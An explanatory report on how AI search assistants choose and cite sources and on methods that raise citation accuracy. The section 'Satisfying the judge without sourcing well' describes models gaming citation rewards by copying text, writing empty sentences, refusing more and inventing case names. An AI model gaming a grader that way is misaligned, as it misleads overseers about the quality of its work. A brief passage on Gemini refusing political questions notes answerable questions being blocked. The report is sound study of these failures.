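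A licence can give one assistant access to a source that is closed to others. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* found that some news outlets blocked every popular AI crawler except the one run by a company they had an agreement with. When such an agreement starts or ends, an assistant's sources can change even if its model doesn't.

### Copies in place of originals

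An early test showed that neither a licence nor an open website guarantees a correct link. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia University's Tow Center in March 2025, tested eight AI search tools on ten articles from each of 20 publishers. The researchers gave the tools an excerpt from each article and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article in the first three results.

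The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 had links that led to error pages.

Some tools found the right article but linked to a copy. Perplexity Pro did this for three of ten articles from the Texas Tribune, even though the newspaper was Perplexity's partner. USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT still cited one of its articles by linking to a copy on Yahoo News.

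Licensing deals had no consistent effect on accuracy. Time had agreements with both OpenAI and Perplexity and was among the publishers whose articles the tools identified most accurately. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner also had an agreement with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the paper's ten articles and gave no link to it. Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, said the AI companies intended to show partners' content accurately but hadn't promised to do so every time.

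The test is limited because few people ask an assistant to identify an article from an excerpt, and the researchers submitted each excerpt to each tool only once. The products have also changed a lot since the tests in February 2025.

### How much to read and which model answers

Every extra search makes the user wait longer, and every extra page adds text that the company must pay to process. Developers can often limit that text. The limits in consumer apps are less clear, but the data that ChatGPT's website sends to a user's browser shows some of what happens.

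Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, collected this data between March and July 2026 for three versions of ChatGPT's fast Instant mode and one of its slower Thinking mode:

| ChatGPT setting | Searches per answer | Pages retrieved | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2.4 | 39 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.1 | 19 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.5 | 23 | 6.5 |
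| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11.8 | 74 | 7.8 |

GPT-5.3 Instant ran about half as many searches as GPT-5.2 Instant and retrieved about half as many pages, but cited almost as many. OpenAI may have wanted to save time or money, or the newer model may have learned to search less. The data don't show which explanation is right, or whether the links supported the claims. The comparison is also rough, because the researchers tested GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking on fewer questions than the other two models.

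The language of the searches also changed. For questions in Chinese, GPT-5.2 Instant searched in both Chinese and English 97% of the time, while GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 searched only in English more than two-thirds of the time. English searches may find better pages on some subjects, but they probably also lead to more English sources, which some people asking in Chinese can't read.

The choice of model partly determines how much searching is done. GPT-5.4 Thinking searched in several rounds in 71% of its answers, while GPT-5.5 Instant did so in 4%. Amani and colleagues also found that reasoning models search more often than other models on the same service.

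Users may not know which model answered. During repeated tests, Jiang and colleagues twice found that ChatGPT had silently switched to another model, after 14 answers in one session and 16 in the other. They don't know why, but a service might do this to limit the cost of heavy use. Auditors who don't check for these switches could blame the wrong model for a bad citation.

Developers also get different sources from those that app users see. Jiang and colleagues sent the same questions to similar models through OpenAI's service for developers, 20 times each, and collected up to five pages of Google results for each question. Together, the two sets of results contained only 26% to 28% of the pages that ChatGPT had cited. Much of the mismatch may be ordinary variation, because ChatGPT often retrieved different pages when asked the same question again. Even so, a citation score measured through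 the developer service may not apply to the app.

### How many links to show

Strauss and colleagues call the difference between the pages a model visits and the pages it cites the "attribution gap". These are the medians for each group of models in their 2025 data:

| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Attribution gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |

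GPT-4o appears to cite every page it read, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's logs list few pages other than the ones it cited. Gemini gave no clickable citation in 92% of its answers. The logs may also partly explain that figure, because Google's developer service can return links separately from the text, and the study counted only citations within the text.

A gap isn't necessarily a fault. The study assumed that every page in a log was relevant, but a model may open a page that has nothing useful in it. The study also didn't check whether the cited pages supported the claims, so a model could close its gap by citing pages that don't support them.

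To see how visiting more pages affects the number of citations, Strauss and colleagues compared pairs of models that had answered the same question. Each extra page a model visited came with 0.19 to 0.45 extra citations, depending on the model. Ten more pages would therefore come with about two more citations from one model and four or five from another.

Strauss and colleagues take this range as evidence that companies' design choices, rather than technical limits, determine how many sources get credit. But the range runs from a standard Sonar model to a Sonar reasoning model, so the difference between the models may account for much of it. Changing only a setting had a small effect. Telling GPT-4o the user's country raised its figure from 0.39 to 0.43.

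In the newer conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, ChatGPT cited a shrinking share of the pages it retrieved: 17.5% for GPT-4o, 14.7% for GPT-5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.2. The number of links may not have fallen, because if an answer has room for about six links regardless of how many pages the search returns, the share falls whenever the search returns more.

Products from the same company can also differ in how many links they show. Grok's answers averaged 0.7 links in the donated conversations, while Grok 4.3's averaged 5.7 through xAI's developer service. Display choices are only one possible explanation, because the questions and model versions also differed and the exported conversations may not include every link.

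Fewer links make an answer easier to read, especially on a phone, but leave some claims without linked evidence. Depending on the service and the test, between 14% and 53% of the claims from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had support only in pages the assistant retrieved but did not cite. The model may not have drawn the claims from those pages, but links to them would have let readers check the claims. OpenAI's separate list of consulted pages keeps the text uncluttered, but readers have to work out which page supports which claim.

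### Whether to answer

When a search finds no good source, the assistant can say so or answer anyway. In the Tow Center's test, ChatGPT never declined to answer, though it misidentified 134 of the 200 articles and expressed doubt in only 15 answers. Copilot declined more questions than it answered, although none of the 20 publishers blocked its crawler.

This choice explains a surprising result in the test. The paid versions, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, identified more articles correctly than the free Perplexity and Grok 2, but they also gave more wrong answers. An example with invented numbers shows how both can happen:

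| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right answers as a share of all answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free version | 35 | 25 | 40 | 58% |
| Paid version | 45 | 50 | 5 | 47% |

The paid version helps more people, but each answer it gives is less trustworthy. Which version is better depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Someone looking for a half-remembered article may welcome a guess, but someone checking a quotation for publication would be better off being told that the source couldn't be found.

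A company can use instructions as well as training to change how often its assistant declines to answer. In early 2025, Gemini refused questions about excerpts that seemed political and told users it couldn't currently help with elections and political figures. A rule like this prevents some wrong citations, but it also blocks questions the assistant could have answered correctly.

Later studies have covered parts of what the Tow Center tested. The BBC's second round of news questions found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity had improved their sourcing by mid-2025. In the donated conversations, about 2% or less of the links assistants took from their search results were apparently invented, so broken links seem to be much rarer than in Grok 3's answers. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *AI News Audit* (2026) tested four models on 2,267 Canadian news stories, but with web search off. None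 of these studies compared paid and free versions on the same questions, so it is unclear whether paying users still get more wrong answers.

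## Methods that raise citation accuracy

Developers can improve citation accuracy during training, while the model writes an answer, or after it has drafted one. Researchers have tested methods at each stage, mostly on small open models, and several produced large gains. But a method that fixes one kind of bad citation usually leaves another kind in place, and some methods raise citation scores by making answers less useful.

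### Rewards that score citations

An outcome reward doesn't depend on the links in an answer, so one remedy is to add a reward for good links. DeepRubric, the training method by Zhu and colleagues, does this and also changes how the practice questions are made.

The method starts from evidence and works back to a question. A language model takes a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers and splits it into narrower questions. It retrieves documents for each question, then splits the questions again, up to three levels down. The resulting "evidence tree" has about 54 questions on average. The model picks about five of the narrowest ones, merges them into a single research task and writes a rubric of about seven criteria for a good report. For the Bob Marley Museum, one criterion might be that the report gives 1986 as the opening year, with the Gleaner's article attached as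 evidence. Other criteria require reasoning, such as a comparison. GPT-5.1 checked every task, rewrote 91.5% and dropped about 8%, which left 9,064.

Criteria built this way are better at catching errors. Zhu and colleagues changed three to five facts in a copy of each of 750 reports. The original scored higher than the altered copy in 93.9% of cases under the tree-based criteria, compared with 86.8% under criteria written from the question and some search results.

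During training, each report earns a weighted score:

Reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching

Citations = 0.6 × support + 0.4 × form

Zhu and colleagues adapted the support part from *DR Tulu* (2025). A judge model rates each cited claim as fully supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), and its source as relevant (1) or not (0). The two ratings combine as a harmonic mean. A claim with no link scores 0 if it needs a source and 1 if it doesn't. The form part depends on the number of links, how evenly they are spread through the report and whether they lead to retrieved sources.

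Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They measured its citations on a set of scientific questions and its answers on another benchmark, ResearchQA:

| Stage of training | Citation precision | Citation recall | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with search | 53.7% | 40.3% | 46.3 |
| After 200 worked examples | 83.9% | 61.4% | 64.8 |
| After 75 steps with the reward | 89.3% | 72.1% | 74.2 |
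| After 140 steps with the reward | 91.5% | 72.2% | 75.2 |

Answers and citations improved together. About 30 of the 38 points gained in precision, and 21 of the 32 in recall, came from imitating GPT-5.1's worked examples, before the citation reward was introduced. The follow-up experiments changed how the criteria were written but kept the citation reward, so they don't show how much that reward contributed.

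Other experiments give more direct evidence that such rewards help. In Chen and colleagues' medical experiment, a reward that included citations prevented the damage that outcome training caused. Zhang and colleagues combined an outcome reward with one that requires an agent to name each intermediate fact, cite a source for it and connect the facts to the final answer. On several search benchmarks, agents trained this way did better than agents trained on outcomes alone.

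Training DeepRubric cost about $1,700, mostly for 750 hours of GPU time. DR Tulu took about 9,700 GPU hours and at least $30,000 to reach a similar overall result. Training larger models would cost far more, and the judge has to rate the claims in every practice report.

The trained model still left many claims without full support. Ai2's ScholarQA, a fixed sequence of steps built on Claude Sonnet, scored higher on both precision (92.4%) and recall (81.2%), so a well-designed process can do as much as this training. The reward also doesn't test citation faithfulness, because the judge receives only the claim and the source. Training search agents on right answers doesn't seem to improve faithfulness either. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) found no measurable change.

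### Satisfying the judge without sourcing well

A model can raise its citation score without citing better. In DeepRubric's formula, a partly supported claim with a relevant source scores 0.67, while a linking phrase that needs no source scores 1. Replacing a partly supported visitor figure with "Visitor numbers also matter" would therefore raise the part of the score that measures support. A report with tidy, well-spread links that support nothing would still get 40% of the citation score. The rubric, which carries half of the total weight, discourages both tactics because a vague report fails its factual criteria.

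Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show what can happen without such a counterweight. They rewarded Qwen3.5-9B only for the share of its sentences that the retrieved passages supported, then tried two common safeguards:

| Training | Supported sentences | Text copied from passages | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
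| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward for support | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Same, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Same, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

An empty sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. With the plain reward, the model mostly copied and almost stopped writing. Each time a penalty blocked one shortcut, the model switched to another.

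Copying works because a copied sentence is nearly always supported:

Score = support for own sentences + share copied × (support for copied sentences − support for own sentences)

Suppose that passages support 80% of the sentences a model writes itself and 96% of those it copies (invented numbers). If the model copies 75% of its sentences instead of 40%, its score rises from 86.4% to 92%, although the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable.

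Pham and colleagues' reward gives credit only to sentences that the model wrote itself, that say more than the question did and that the passages support. It also scores each sentence separately, so a copied sentence gains nothing from being in a good answer. Across four small models and five sets of questions, the error rate of the models' own sentences fell by 38% at the median, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Two judge models rated the answers about as good overall as the untrained models' answers. The reward compares sentences with all the retrieved passages and ignores links, so a model could still link a supported sentence to the wrong page.

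Rewarding citations for their form alone is riskier. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model trained with a reward that encouraged citations went from about 0.06 to 0.61 citations per answer. Its answers to 84 test questions contained 12 case names. All 12 passed a format check, but five were "Boxx v. Long", which the paper interprets as a memorised pattern. Confirming which cases exist would require searching a case database.

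### Choosing the evidence before writing

Developers can change the order in which a model works instead of training it to cite well. *LAQuer* (2025) describes a passage-first method in which the model highlights useful passages in its sources, groups them by the sentence each will support, and then writes one sentence per group, taking the earlier sentences into account. For the museum question, it would highlight the Gleaner's report of the opening before writing "1986", so the software would already have the link to attach.

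This method needs extra model calls, so it is slower and more expensive than citing in a single pass. It may also narrow the answer, since the model is supposed to leave out anything it hasn't highlighted. It can't correct for a search that missed the best page, and the model can still misread a highlighted passage or drop a qualifier when rewording it.

A simpler rule is to let the model cite only what it has retrieved. *ATTRICITE* (2026) applies this rule to a small model trained to work out which paper a scholarly passage cites. The model has to choose from papers it has retrieved from Semantic Scholar, an index of research, so it can't name one that doesn't exist. It can still choose the wrong paper, and it can't cite the right one if its searches didn't find it. Rao and colleagues suggest similarly limiting web links to pages the model has visited.

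Software can also control the quotation itself. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) required a quotation after every claim and compared three ways of getting one. The first only instructs the model to quote exactly. The second uses software to block any next word that departs from the stored document while the model is quoting. The third lets the model quote freely, then replaces a nearly exact quotation with the closest passage in the document the model named.

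The table shows how well Qwen3-8B's citations matched the expected document and the expected passage, each as an F1 score out of 100, on general, biomedical and expert questions:

| Method | General: document / passage | Biomedical: document / passage | Expert: document / passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 33.9 / 12.8 | 58.1 / 6.2 | 56.4 / 5.6 |
| Blocking other words | 74.6 / 55.1 | 43.4 / 17.4 | 65.8 / 27.2 |
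| Matching afterwards | 81.0 / 61.9 | 49.3 / 24.2 | 53.9 / 28.4 |

Both kinds of software helped this model find the right passage, but most of its biomedical and expert quotations still didn't match the expected text. Some of those quotations may have come from other passages that also supported the claim. The benefit depends on the model. On the biomedical questions, Gemma 3 12B's passage score fell from 28.8 with instructions alone to about 21 with either kind of software.

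Blocking guarantees that a quotation is genuine but not that it is the right one. On the biomedical questions, 82% of the citations pointed to the first two of five documents, which suggests that the models relied too heavily on whatever came first. With blocking, the software also discards the whole answer if the model still can't follow the format after three more tries. An answer with a quotation after every claim is easier to check but tiring to read.

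Saxena and colleagues tested a method in which the model reasons step by step and cites as it writes. The method took 3 to 17 seconds per answer, depending on the dataset. On the dataset where it was fastest, its precision was 100%, but its citations covered only 27% of what they could have.

### Checking that links work

Once a draft exists, the cheapest check is whether its links open. Rao and colleagues released a short program called urlhealth that tries each address and looks up missing pages in the Wayback Machine. It reports whether a link works, is dead, was probably invented or can't be classified. Three models could call the program while answering 435 expert-written questions, and replace or remove bad links before finishing:

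| Model | Non-working links before | Non-working links after | Average rounds of correction | Links the program couldn't classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.5 | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 1.6 | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 4.1 | 20.2% |

The final rates are slightly too low because they leave out the unclassified links. When the researchers opened 600 of those in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, including the unclassified links would add about 2 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and Claude and 1 point for Gemini, so the program still removed most of the bad links.

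Besides the extra rounds, the check may have reduced the number of sources. GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per question in Rao and colleagues' main audit, but 11 when it had the program. Claude went from 28 to 18, while Gemini hardly changed. The instructions may also have differed, so the check may not be the only reason for the drops.

The model also has to act on the results. GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, called the program but kept proposing addresses the program had flagged, in some cases for up to 14 rounds. Of its final links, 7.5% didn't work.

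This remedy would have fixed very little in Onweller and colleagues' audit, because nearly all the commercial models' links already worked. The usual fault was that the linked page didn't contain the claim.

### Checking that sources match

A judge model can read each cited page and reject links that don't support their claims. The result depends on how often it errs in each direction. Suppose that a draft has 100 citations, of which 60 support their claims, and that the judge accepts 80% of the good ones and rejects 85% of the bad ones (invented numbers, but close to what Leung and colleagues measured). It keeps 48 good citations and 6 bad ones:

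Precision before = 60 ÷ 100 = 60%

Precision after = 48 ÷ 54 ≈ 89%

Precision rises by 29 points, but 12 good citations disappear and 46 claims need a new source, more cautious wording or deletion. If the assistant keeps searching until the judge accepts a page, the judge will accept some pages by mistake. Even when a page does support the claim, the model may not have used it to arrive at that claim.

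Cost is another obstacle. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) built small models to check medical claims against articles because using a leading model such as GPT-5 for every check is too expensive. An assistant that checks before it answers also makes the user wait.

One automatic check did very well on medical references. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports on a preprint by Shin, Lee and colleagues, who had three models write 270 cardiology reviews with web search on. They compared all 8,050 references with PubMed and found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Only 0.6% of the errors were complete inventions, while in 77% the PubMed number was real but belonged to a different article.

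The researchers then tried chain-of-verification. In its general form, a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers each question separately without letting the draft influence the result, and then corrects the draft. Yesil Science doesn't describe how the researchers adapted these steps to references. On 270 references that experts had also judged, the method caught 60 of the 62 bad ones and accepted 98.6% of the good ones, wrongly flagging about three. At those rates, checking 1,000 of GPT-5.5's references would catch about 111 of 115 bad ones and wrongly flag about 12 good ones.

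Yesil Science describes the problem as real papers being cited for claims they don't contain. But a checker can find a mismatched PubMed number by comparing two records, without reading the paper, so the results don't establish that the method would do as well when the reference is correct and the paper doesn't support the claim. The study also covered only cardiology.

### Testing before release

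A company could use several of these methods and still release a version that cites less accurately than the last one. To catch this, it could test both versions on the same fixed set of questions, some of them private. It could set separate limits for right answers and for supported claims, because a single combined score could hide a loss of support behind a gain in right answers. The test should also count refusals and the number of supported claims per answer, so that a version can't pass by saying less, as Pham and colleagues' model did. Testing each model with each search tool would help trace any drop to its cause.

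The company should state in advance the largest drop it will accept. It isn't enough to find no statistically significant drop, because a small test will often miss a real one. A safer rule is to approve the new version only if the whole margin of error lies within the limit. The table applies this rule with a limit of 3 points. It uses the earlier invented example, in which a question-by-question comparison on 100 questions had a margin of 3.8 points, and assumes that four times as many questions halve the margin:

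| Questions | Measured drop | Plausible range | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 point | A gain of 2.8 to a drop of 4.8 | Test more questions |
| 400 | 1 point | A gain of 0.9 to a drop of 2.9 | Release |
| 400 | 4 points | A drop of 2.1 to 5.9 | Hold back |

A test of 400 questions is practical for a large company. Liu and colleagues' annotators needed four minutes per answer, so one person could check every answer from one version in about 27 hours, although research reports would take much longer. A judge model could do most of the checking, with people reviewing a sample.

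The judge should be a different model from any used in training, since the new version may have learned to satisfy a judge it was trained with. Pham and colleagues, for example, used a judge from another model family. The judge's standards also have to stay the same. Naboulsi's judge became stricter during the study, so Naboulsi judged answers again and reported which way the correction went. A company that replaces its judge can rescore the old version's answers, as Ai2 did.

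If the company changes the search engine or the instructions after release, the score from the release test no longer applies to the product, so the company would have to repeat the test with every such change.

Some developers publish parts of such a test. Perplexity's *DRACO* includes citation scores for successive models. Anthropic's public summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5 includes honesty tests, but none of them cover web citations. Neither document sets a limit on how far citation accuracy may fall in a new release.
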